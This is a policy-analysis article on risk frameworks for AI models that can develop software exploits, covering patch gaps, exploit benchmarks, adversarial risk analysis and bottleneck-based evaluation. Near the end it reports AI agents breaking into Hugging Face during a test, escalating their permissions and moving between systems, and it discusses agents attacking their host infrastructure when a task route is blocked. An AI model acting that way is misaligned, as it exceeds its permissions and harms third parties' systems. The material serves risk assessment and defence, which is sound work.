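# Adversarial risk frameworks for dual-use AI, applied to exploit development

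## What exploit development is and why it has two uses

Exploit development means turning a software flaw into code, or a specially made input, that uses the flaw to do something the system should forbid. Criminals and intelligence services do it to break into computers. Defenders do it too, mostly to find out whether a flaw matters. AI models can now do some of this work on their own, so the companies that build them and the governments that oversee those companies have to decide how much of the ability to release, to whom and with what precautions. An adversarial risk framework is a procedure for making such decisions when the risk comes from an actor who pursues a goal and adapts to defences. No single standard defines the term, and such frameworks combine parts of risk analysis, threat modelling and capability testing.

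### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use to break a security rule. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of such flaws, defines the term slightly more broadly in *Vulnerability*, as any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Vulnerabilities can arise from coding mistakes, design decisions or unexpected interactions between systems. The consequences range from a stranger reading private data to physical damage and injury.

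Researchers find many vulnerabilities by reading code, and many more by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it misbehave. Often the first visible result is a crash. A crash can be a nuisance if people depend on the program, but it doesn't give anyone control of it. To gain control, the exploit's developer has to find a way to use the flaw to make the program do a chosen thing that its owner forbade, such as opening a protected file or running the attacker's code.

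Turning a crash into control of a program is hard. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 898 real vulnerabilities. Each task starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Even with two hours per task and standard defences switched off, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for only 157 of the 898. Human specialists also find this step hard, because it requires exact reasoning about what a program does in memory while it runs, and usually several partial gains that build on one another.

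Much of the difficulty is deliberate. Operating systems and browsers have mitigations, which are defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit, even ones nobody has found yet. One common mitigation randomises the memory addresses of a program's code and data so that an attacker cannot predict them. Another, the sandbox, confines a program so that an attacker who takes control of it gains little else. An exploit that works against a bare test program may therefore fail against a hardened target, meaning one its owners have patched, carefully configured and protected with current mitigations. When Wang and colleagues turned on the standard mitigations, the models' success rates fell substantially, but not to zero.

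A working exploit is also not a completed attack. According to the engineering society IEEE, harm requires an attacker who can exploit the vulnerability and a path to reach it. There may be no such path to a flaw in a machine with no outside connection. An intruder who gets in still has to find something of value, avoid notice, and steal, spy or extort. Some of that work needs no exploits. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* separates exploits from malware, the software adversaries use to compromise systems, because plenty of malware contains no exploit.

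*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 casework of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, but they accounted for 32% of intrusions. Attackers began the rest by other means, including deceptive phone calls (11%) and access left over from an earlier compromise (10%). The telecoms company Verizon, which pools data from many organisations, also ranks exploitation first in its 2026 report, though according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) this is the first time in 19 years that it has displaced stolen credentials. The two companies count different incidents, so their rankings for earlier years differ. By either company's count, better exploits would not help with a good deal of crime.

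### Disclosure and the patch gap

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has had zero days to fix it. An n-day is publicly known but still unpatched on some systems. Attackers prize zero-days because no patch exists. N-days are easier to obtain and remain exploitable on those unpatched systems.

When things go well, coordinated vulnerability disclosure takes a flaw from secret to fixed. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the process as a way to reduce the adversary's advantage while a fix is being prepared. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer or if many vendors share the problem. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against the others in its queue, then writes and tests a patch. The parties announce the flaw and the remedy together, and the deployers, the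 people who run the software, install the patch only after that.

Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret under an embargo until the announcement. A leak becomes more likely with each additional party and week, and someone else can find the flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using it is usually a reason to publish sooner.

Publication also helps attackers, because anyone who studies a patch can see what the vendor changed. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that, for this reason, a coordinated announcement typically leaves out the proof of concept, a small exploit that demonstrates the flaw. This slows attackers but doesn't stop them, and they race to exploit the flaw before deployers install the patch. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap.

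Deployers are losing ground in that race. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, according to the same figures. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, drawing on the same Verizon report, gives the previous median as 32 days and adds that the typical organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities over the same year. Some old systems remain vulnerable because their makers no longer issue patches.

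A second measure, the mean time to exploit, looks even worse. Google's analysts put it at 63 days after the patch's release in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. On average, exploitation now starts before a patch is available. The measure covers only vulnerabilities that attackers did exploit, historically 5 to 6% of those discovered according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, and a few zero-days that stayed secret for months can lower the mean. Even with these caveats, it shows the limit of fast patching, which protects against n-days but not against attacks that begin before the patch is released.

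### Why defenders write exploits

No organisation can fix everything at once, so defenders need to know which flaws are dangerous. A working exploit is the most convincing evidence that a flaw is. Wang and colleagues list three defensive uses for exploits: judging severity, prioritising patches, and checking that mitigations work.

The vendor is the first who needs to know how severe a flaw is. Many of the reports it has to sort through describe problems it already knows about or are too vague to reproduce. The Center for Internet Security describes backlogs so heavy that some bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports, have shut down, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. A report is much harder to dispute when it includes a demonstration of the flaw.

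Exploit development helps defenders decide which vulnerabilities to patch first. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies a new rule for ranking vulnerabilities. The rule considers four factors: whether the affected system faces the public internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attacker could fully automate the exploitation, and whether success would give control of the system. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. The last two factors concern exploits, and often nobody can assess them with confidence until someone has tried to write one. Assessing them saves labour by showing which flaws can wait. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day class while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop reports. Tod Beardsley,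 who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects the three-day deadline to apply often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet it.

Defenders also use exploits to test systems. CERT/CC publishes a selection of exploits along with rules for detecting intrusions, and its *PoC Exploits* says the purpose is to help people identify, test and mitigate vulnerable systems. Companies hire red teams, groups that attack a client's network with permission, for much the same reason, because a defence that looks sound on paper may fail against a real attack.

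Whether an exploit is defensive depends on the permission, the target and what happens next, not on the code itself. A demonstration that convinces a hospital's administrator that the remote-access gateway is open would also let a thief in. A defender can usually stop after a single success on a test machine, once a harmless effect has proved the point. An attacker wants something that works repeatedly on other people's systems without raising an alarm, so a proof of concept often needs further work before it is much use in a crime. That work is also exploit development, and an AI model that can produce the proof of concept may be able to do some of it.

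An exploit also benefits attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can use it as soon as it works, while defenders benefit only after a vendor has written a patch and thousands of owners have installed it. From then on, the patch protects all of those owners against any attacker who tries to exploit that flaw.

Exploit development differs from dual-use biology, where knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher might also help someone build a weapon. Digital attacks happen daily, so analysts have far more evidence to work from. A finished exploit also costs nothing to copy, whereas someone making a biological weapon has to grow and handle a pathogen. But a vendor can patch software and send the fix to every user. Just Security argues that this makes giving defenders early access to a powerful model uniquely effective against cyber risk, while other kinds of risk may need a different response.

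### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, judged its hacking ability too dangerous for general release, and gave access to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June CISA (2026) justified its new patching rule partly by saying that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), who represent the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, tied the warning to the models' ability to identify and exploit vulnerabilities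 at speed and scale. The three-page statement offers no data. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, a report for Reuters, called it light on details and mostly a restatement of core advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The incident figures for 2025 do not show the change the agencies warned of. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon's researchers, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on AI, though they expect new models to make it worse. But both sets of figures end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they cannot show what models of that strength will do. Governments and companies had to decide how far to act on the agencies' forecast before incident data could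 confirm or refute it.

### The vocabulary of risk

A threat actor is a person or group that attacks systems. Analysts describe threat actors by their goals, skill, money and patience. The nearest term from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *threat source*, is broader because it also includes situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. The distinction is basic to an adversarial framework because attackers, unlike accidents, can look for another way in after someone closes the first.

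A threat model is a stated account of who could cause which harm, by what steps and against which defences. In an invented example, a ransomware gang with ordinary programming skills enters regional hospitals through remote-access devices that have gone unpatched for weeks, encrypts the patient records and demands payment. Because the account is specific, people can argue with it. If the hospitals patch those devices within a day, or keep copies of the records that the gang cannot reach, a known step in the account no longer works.

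The baseline is what the threat actor could achieve without the AI model. It is usually above zero, because the gang already has published proofs of concept, ordinary hacking tools and whatever other AI models it can get. Uplift is how much access to the model improves on that baseline. Suppose the gang needs 21 days to turn a newly announced vulnerability into a working exploit, and a hospital takes 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's figures. The gang then has 22 days to attack. If a model cuts the development time to 2 days, the gang has 41 days to attack, an uplift of 19 days by this measure. The same model adds nothing on that flaw against a hospital that patches within a day. Uplift therefore depends on the attacker and the defences as much as on the model.

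A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are the AI developer's measures against misuse or theft of the model and unauthorised actions by it. A threshold might be "can produce working exploits for hardened targets without human help". Developers can test for such an ability before release, when nobody yet knows which threat actors will gain access or how quickly their targets will patch their systems.

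## What a risk framework built around an adversary contains

There is no single standard for adversarial risk frameworks, so anyone who builds one has to draw on several fields. Official guidance, including NIST's AI 800-1 on the misuse of dual-use models, covers part of what is needed. Much of the rest comes from research on terrorism, where analysts have long argued about how to estimate a risk that depends on an adversary's decision.

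### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

National security analysts often start with a product:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, applies this formula to AI. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that open a path to harm. Vulnerability is any weakness, in institutions as well as software, that lets the threat through, and consequence is the resulting harm. Analysts who want a number usually treat threat as the probability of an attack, vulnerability as the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence as the loss.

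A companion briefing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, takes cyber attacks as its example. AI tools can raise the threat by speeding up the steps of an intrusion, including exploit development, so that people who already mean harm can act faster, more cheaply and with less expertise. Vulnerability comes from complicated systems and from staff who can fall for targeted deception, and consequence grows when a breach in one system spreads to others.

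The formula helps people find places to intervene. Against the ransomware gang, arrests would lower the threat, faster patching would lower the hospitals' vulnerability, and backups that the gang cannot reach would limit the consequence. An analyst who leaves out threat will overrate attacks that nobody has the skill or the wish to attempt. But the federation calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation, partly because threat actors adapt and weaknesses shift as defenders act.

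### What the formula misses

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A defender runs two systems. Attacks on system A succeed with probability 0.6, and each success causes a loss of 100. Attacks on system B succeed with probability 0.3, and each success causes a loss of 150. In the past, 80% of attacks went to A and 20% to B, so the expected loss per attack is 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 150 = 57. The defender has the resources to harden A until attacks on it succeed with probability 0.2. If attackers keep to their 80/20 split, the expected loss per attack falls to 25.

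If the attacker instead always picks the target with the higher expected damage, they choose A before the hardening, since its expected damage is 60 and B's is 45. Hardening lowers A's expected damage to 20, so the attacker switches to B and the expected loss is 45. That is a reduction of 15, rather than the 32 the defender counted on. Part of the money was wasted, because once the success probability for A is down to 0.45, the two systems are equally attractive and further work on A doesn't reduce the expected loss from this attacker.

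In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised the methods that the US Department of Homeland Security used to protect infrastructure. An intelligent attacker takes the defences into account when choosing what to do, so an analyst who assigns the attack a probability without modelling that choice can get the risk badly wrong. Cox proposed that the defender first predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose a defence with those responses in mind.

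Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose half of all hospitals patch slowly. Each of these has a 50% chance of being attacked, and an attack on it has an 80% chance of succeeding. The other half patch quickly, and for them both chances are 10%. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability gives a 13.5% chance that a typical hospital suffers a successful attack. Calculating the risk for each group and then averaging gives 20.5%. Multiplying the averages misses about a third of the risk because attackers prefer the hospitals that are easiest to enter.

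Publishing a risk estimate can also change the risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker who reads the ranking. The attacker rules out the top two, expecting defenders to be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are too hard. He then carries out the third, which makes even a careful ranking wrong. Attackers could respond to CISA's patching rule in the same way, since they can work out which flaws agencies will leave until the next upgrade. The rule partly corrects for this, because signs that attackers are using a flaw count towards moving it up the queue.

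Even good records of past attacks can mislead a defender. In another of Brown and Cox's hypothetical examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so a defender would naturally protect against A. But elite attackers carried out nearly all the A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, B succeeded more often than A (91% against 50% for elite attackers, 10% against 5% for ordinary ones). Blocking A would push both groups towards B, roughly doubling their success rate. Incident statistics for exploits also mix skilled and unskilled attackers, and an AI model that gives ordinary attackers some of the elite's skill would change the mix.

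### Modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the fixed attack probability with a model of how the attacker decides. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced the method, using auctions as their main application, and researchers have since carried it over to terrorism and computer security. The analyst takes the defender's side, works out what the attacker would probably do under each available defence, and then picks the defence with the lowest expected loss. In symbols, the expected loss under defence *d* is

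*L*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *d*) × *l*(*d*, *a*)

The sum runs over every option *a* available to the attacker, including not attacking. The term *p*(*a* | *d*) is the probability that the attacker chooses *a* when faced with *d*, and *l*(*d*, *a*) is the loss the defender should then expect. In the two-system example, the mistake was to use the same attack probabilities before and after the hardening.

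According to Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the hardest quantity in the method to obtain is *p*(*a* | *d*), the probability of the attacker's choice. They usually estimate it by simulation. The analyst sets a range for each uncertainty about the attacker, such as how much they value a success and how likely they think one is. A computer draws one value from each range, finds the attack that would best serve such an attacker, and repeats this many times. An attack that comes out best in 30% of the draws gets a probability of 0.3.

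Rios and Rios Insua give an example of those ranges in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The Department of Homeland Security is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and hijackers must decide whether to strike without knowing what it chose. The department thinks a hijacking would succeed with probability 0.1 if marshals are aboard and 0.8 if they are not. It doesn't know what the hijackers believe, so it lets their estimate fall anywhere from 0 to 0.5 with marshals and from 0.5 to 1 without. It also allows for two classes of attacker. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the first class, which can reason about the department's choice, and has no information on how the second would analyse that choice.

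This can go on endlessly, with the department guessing what the hijackers guess about the department. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the information runs out, use a deliberately vague estimate, and check how much the answer depends on it. Banks and colleagues add that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

The analyst may not even know how the attacker makes decisions, whether by calculation, by habit or by some other rule. Banks and colleagues call this concept uncertainty, and keep it apart from uncertainty about the attacker's goals and from plain chance in how an attack turns out. The two-system example already contains it, since one attacker sticks to old habits and the other compares targets. Suppose the defender could also spread the same budget over both systems, which would bring the success probability down to 0.4 for A and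 0.2 for B. The expected losses are then:

| Defence | Attacker keeps to the 80/20 habit | Attacker picks the more damaging target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 60 |
| Harden A only | 25 | 45 |
| Spread the budget | 38 | 40 |

A defender who thinks the two kinds of attacker are equally likely should harden A, which gives an expected loss of 35, compared with 39 for the alternative. The alternative becomes the better choice if the defender thinks the chance of a habitual attacker is below about 28%.

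An attacker's goals matter as much as their habits. Suppose the attacker wants only to get in somewhere and does not care how much damage follows. If the defender hardens A to 0.31, this attacker still prefers A, and the expected loss is 31. If the defender hardens A further, to 0.2, the attacker moves to B, so the extra security raises the expected loss to 45.

Defences can also deter attackers. In a small example from *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021), the attacker gains 60 by attacking an undefended system but does best by leaving a defended one alone. Defending is therefore the right choice, and the attacker probably won't attack. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) adds a recovery move. The defender sets up controls, the attacker studies them and attacks, and the defender then recovers.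 A defender who can restore systems quickly loses less from a successful attack.

An AI developer is in a similar position when it sets the terms for using a model. Attackers see those terms and can try to get round the safeguards, switch to another model or carry on without one. A strict safeguard therefore works like hardening system A. Even if it keeps every attacker away from the model, it prevents only the harm they could have done with it beyond what they can do with the next best tool.

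### The seven components

A framework for judging an exploit-development capability needs the parts below. No single source lists them in this form. They follow from the formula, the objections to it and the attacker modelling that answers those objections.

| Component | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Actors and goals | Incident records, intelligence, known misuse of earlier models | A list of threat actors with the goals, skill, money and patience of each, given as ranges |
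| Paths to harm | The actor list and knowledge of the systems at risk | The steps from getting the model to doing damage, and the defence at each step |
| Baseline | The tools, published exploits and other models that each actor already has | Time, cost and chance of success on each path without the model |
| Measured capability | Tests with serious elicitation, including tests on hardened targets | How far, how reliably and how cheaply the model can carry out each step |
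| Defenders' response | Patching times, mitigations, safeguards, defenders' own use of the model | Which paths close and when, and where attackers are likely to go next |
| Decision rule | All of the above, the benefits of release, the amount of harm that is acceptable | Release, restrict, add safeguards or withhold |
| Triggers for review | The assumptions behind the decision | Events and dates that reopen it |

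The ransomware gang example shows how the entries depend on each other. The model cut exploit development from 21 days to 2, which gave the gang 19 extra days to attack a hospital that patched slowly. If the hospital responds by patching within 10 days, the uplift shrinks to 8 days, but the gang can no longer break in this way without the model. The gang might also give up on exploits and phone the hospital's staff for a password, a method that tests of exploit development don't cover.

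These figures are invented, but analysts have begun to build numerical models of cyber risk to estimate real ones. A decision rule then determines what the developer does with the estimates. For example, the developer might give the model only to vetted defenders as long as any listed actor would gain more than a week against a typical hospital. Faster patching by the hospital would not yet justify a general release under this rule, because the actor would still gain 8 days. The rule also has to account for the harm of restricting access, because a vendor without the model may leave flaws unfixed that it would have found with it. It is better for the developer to write the rule before the test results arrive, because afterwards it may be under pressure to meet a launch date.

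The triggers for review depend on what would make the decision wrong. A thief might copy the model. Better tools might raise the scores of a model that testers had judged harmless. A rival might publish an equally strong model for anyone to download, which would raise the baseline and leave the original restriction with little purpose. The Federation of American Scientists suggests five questions for AI policymakers, and the last two apply here: what evidence would support or challenge the supposed risk, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. If it won't, an earlier sign or a fixed date should trigger the review.

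### When the model belongs on the list of actors

The federation's first question is whether the relevant actors are people, people working with AI systems, or AI systems themselves. In ordinary misuse, a person attacks, using the model as a tool. The answer is less obvious for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test.

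A framework can list the model itself as an adversary without assuming it is malicious. An agent can pursue a goal and adapt to defences while working on a task its own developer assigned. If one route to the goal is blocked, it may try another, and an agent that can develop exploits may break into somebody else's computer to get there.

When the adversary is the model itself, safeguards against users, such as vetting customers, refusing harmful requests and closing accounts, do little because no user asked for the attack. Developers then have to rely on limiting what the agent can reach, isolating the machines where it runs and monitoring its actions. The baseline also changes, because it makes no sense to ask what the model could do without the model. The useful comparison is with what would have happened if the developer had given the agent fewer permissions or not run it at all.

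Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research where work on AI security would do the most good. Threat modelling for cases in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. It did not make the top ten for importance, although a related project to set rules for what agents may access ranked third on that list. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell testing and monitoring. Listing a model as an actor in the threat model adds little if it only answers questions and cannot run code or reach a network. The case is much stronger for an agent that can do both.

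### Judging the likelihood of misuse

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) offers a simpler procedure for the narrower question of how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use, which an analyst works through in that order.

Plausibility means that the system can do the harmful thing at least once. Testers act as attackers and try to make it happen. They may count a near miss, because further training or better tools might turn it into a success. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a different prompt might have worked. Wang and colleagues' tests have already established plausibility for exploit development.

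At the performance stage, analysts ask how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the job, and whether it beats what attackers already have. For cyber attacks, Goldstein and Sastry suggest several comparisons, including automated tools such as fuzzers, a single expert with specialist software, and a large team of people and machines. Which comparison is fair depends on the threat model. A model that only matches an expert is a large gain for a gang that cannot afford one, but an intelligence service that already employs many might gain little. If the system is expensive and unreliable and its results are no better than those of existing tools, few attackers will use it.

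Observed use covers how people actually misuse a system, who does it and how often. The evidence comes from the developer's own monitoring, journalists and other outside investigators, and incident databases. It is patchy because attackers hide, and careful attackers are the hardest to detect, but it can correct bad guesses. Goldstein and Sastry warn against mirroring, which is assuming that adversaries will misuse a system as the analyst would. They recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection.

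The PPOu framework supplies several parts of the larger framework. Plausibility and performance tests measure capability, the comparison with other tools provides the baseline, and observed use provides evidence for correcting the list of actors and can trigger a review. But Goldstein and Sastry designed the framework to estimate the likelihood of misuse and left prevention outside its scope. It therefore has no decision rule and doesn't account for attackers who change plans after a defence is introduced. Observed use, the third stage, also can't be assessed before a model is released, so developers can rely only on the record of earlier models for that stage.

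### When the attacker's goals are unknown

All of this seems to require knowledge that defenders do not have. Attackers conceal their aims, and running many simulations with a made-up probability does not make it sound. Brown and Cox (2011) make a version of this objection to another analyst, Ezell, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell had answered their criticism by saying that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot do so when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They add that experts' probabilities for what foreign leaders and combatants will do have been slightly less useful than random guesses.

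The objection is weaker for common computer crime. Ransomware gangs attack often, want money and leave records, so analysts can check their guesses about them. The objection is much stronger for a state intelligence service, which may keep an exploit for years for a purpose no outsider can guess.

Brown and Cox recommend considering every attack probability that fits the known facts, and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. In their example, an attacker can strike city A, with a 30% chance of success, or city B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. Protecting both cities is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and turns to A if it would not. It then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only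 B, even though B looks like the obvious city to attack and to protect.

The defender may not know whether the attacker can find out about neither city, B alone, or both. With Brown and Cox's figures, expected deaths across these three cases could reach 342,000 if the defender spends the whole budget on B, but never exceed 144,000 if the defender splits it. Splitting is therefore the safer choice even if the defender doesn't know which case is true. Exploit developers are often like the better-informed attacker, because they can get a copy of the target's software and test an attack in private before using it. A capable model could make that testing take less effort.

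Banks and colleagues complain that analysts who assume the most damaging attack end up recommending expensive protection against opponents who are often less ruthless and calculating than assumed. In the two-system example, spreading the budget limits the loss to 40, while hardening A alone risks a loss of 45. But if the attacker acts out of habit, the defender who spreads the budget loses 38 instead of 25. An AI developer that assumed an attacker with unlimited skill and money would nearly always conclude that it should keep the model from everyone, including defenders.

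A range with stated limits is more useful than a single guess or an unlimited worst case. The defender with two systems only needs to know whether the chance that the attacker is habitual is above or below 28%. If the whole plausible range lies on one side of that figure, more intelligence about the attacker would not change the decision, and Brown and Cox point out that information which cannot change a decision has no value for it. If the range includes 28%, it is worth finding out which side the chance falls on. Someone still has to set the limits, which requires judgement about the threat. Whether to include a hostile intelligence service as well as the ransomware gang is one such judgement, and it can settle, before anyone has run a test, whether a developer releases a model.

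## How to tell which capabilities attackers could use in operations

Once a developer has settled on its list of threat actors, it still has to connect test results to what those actors would do. A model can be very good at security tasks but change few real attacks, either because attackers can already do those tasks or because the model fails at the next step. Analysts therefore have to break exploit development into steps and ask whether, at each one, the model gets a particular actor past something that used to stop or delay them.

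### Six steps from a flaw to an operation

Exploit development has roughly six steps. Developers go back and forth between them, but each step needs a different ability, and a model can be strong at one and weak at the next.

The first step is finding a flaw. Attackers who use n-days can skip it.

Whether a flaw matters depends on who could reach it and what they would gain by exploiting it. Attackers have limited time, so they leave most flaws alone.

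The next two steps are gaining control of the program and overcoming mitigations. A model may manage to gain control only while the mitigations are switched off.

The attacker then has to make the exploit reliable. One success in five attempts is enough for a test, because testers can restart the machine. In an attack, the four failures may crash a hospital's server and lead an engineer to investigate. The target may also run a different version of the software from the one the attacker practised on.

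The last step is fitting the exploit into an operation, whose aims determine what kind of exploit the attacker needs.

### Bottlenecks

If a gang's chances of getting through the six steps were 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 (invented numbers), its chance of completing all six would be their product, 1.9%. A model that finds flaws perfectly would raise the first number to 1 and the product to 2.2%. A model that raises the chance of overcoming mitigations from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise the product to 9.7%. This arithmetic is too simple, since real attackers can retry some steps in private, but it shows why analysts look for the bottleneck, the step that limits the actor, because automating it matters more than automating any other step.

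Figures from 2026 suggest that finding flaws is not attackers' main constraint at present. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, discusses a report in which the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rises sharply while the number that attackers exploit, or seem likely to, stays largely flat. Part of the rise in disclosures comes from cleared backlogs and closer scrutiny of open-source projects. Exploitation can also take months to come to light, so the number known to be exploited may still rise.

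In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) present a method, developed at Google DeepMind, that focuses on bottlenecks in attacks. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time and expertise needed for vulnerability research and exploit development. These requirements used to limit complex attacks mostly to well-resourced actors. Just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, they propose tracking the resources needed for a basket of typical attacks as AI improves.

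Rodriguez and colleagues used records of what attackers do to choose which types of attack to include. One source covered more than 12,000 attempts by known hacking groups from over 20 countries to use Google's Gemini in cyberattacks. It cannot include attackers who used other companies' models or their own. Most of the examples they list are modest, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malware or writing more persuasive emails. They added a public database of major incidents and Mandiant's accounts of breaches, then chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic, two ways of attacking websites, and zero-day attacks.

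To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues divided attacks into the seven phases of the "cyberattack chain", a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated what it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, an expert estimated the working days a median-skilled Google specialist would need without AI, and any direct spending. A second expert checked or commented on every case. The team priced the working days at a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

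| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

Weaponisation means preparing the tools for the attack. It includes much of exploit development but also building malware, so its 35.9% average share of the cost is not a figure for exploits alone. If a model did all the weaponisation for free, an attack with these average shares would cost 64% as much, and the same budget would pay for about one and a half times as many attacks. Free installation would save 3%.

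Measuring a step by its share of an attack's cost understates how much a model helps an actor who cannot do that step at all. A gang without an exploit developer cannot carry out an attack that needs a new exploit unless it buys one. A model that supplies the exploit makes the attack possible rather than cheaper. The survey used a Google specialist as its baseline, so it cannot show where a novice would get stuck. All ten experts also worked for one company and had detailed descriptions of each attack, which may have made some phases look easier than they were for the original attackers.

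The next stage is to test a model on the bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues want testers to measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and whether it can repeat the task across many targets. The results should feed into a "cost differential score", which is higher for models that would make attacks cheaper. So far they have published mostly solve rates and a heat map of possible savings, rather than measured costs. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early model by current standards, which was better at avoiding detection than at exploiting vulnerabilities. They complain that existing tests concentrate on exploitation and neglect evasion and the ability to stay inside a system.

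### Distance to harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the actor instead of the attack. Its "gate" is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its "ladder" is what the actor can use to reach that point, such as expertise, money, infrastructure, access and tools. AI can supply some of what the actor lacks, and whatever is still missing is the actor's distance to harm. A high gate means that the harm is difficult to bring about, not that it would be worse.

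If a ransomware gang already has malware, a way to collect payments and a list of hospitals, but no fast way to turn a new vulnerability into an exploit, a model that provides one may enable it to attack those hospitals. A novice with the same exploit would still lack malware and a way to collect a ransom. A state intelligence service could probably have broken into the hospitals before the model existed.

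CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It calls the capability significantly dangerous if it also lets more people cause the harm, or greatly increases speed, scale, reliability or concealment. CSIS therefore recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Evaluators should also record which human interventions and physical constraints remain, and whether the capability also helps defenders.

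The ladder is an analogy and has no units. It can also mislead if analysts treat an actor's rungs as fixed, because a gang may buy an exploit that it cannot write. Its main use is to make evaluators specify who would have the capability they report. CSIS argues that models climbed much of the ladder on their own in the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, they exploited an unknown vulnerability, expanded their permissions and moved between systems. Evaluators can no longer assume that a person has to take over after the exploit works.

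### Criteria for operational use

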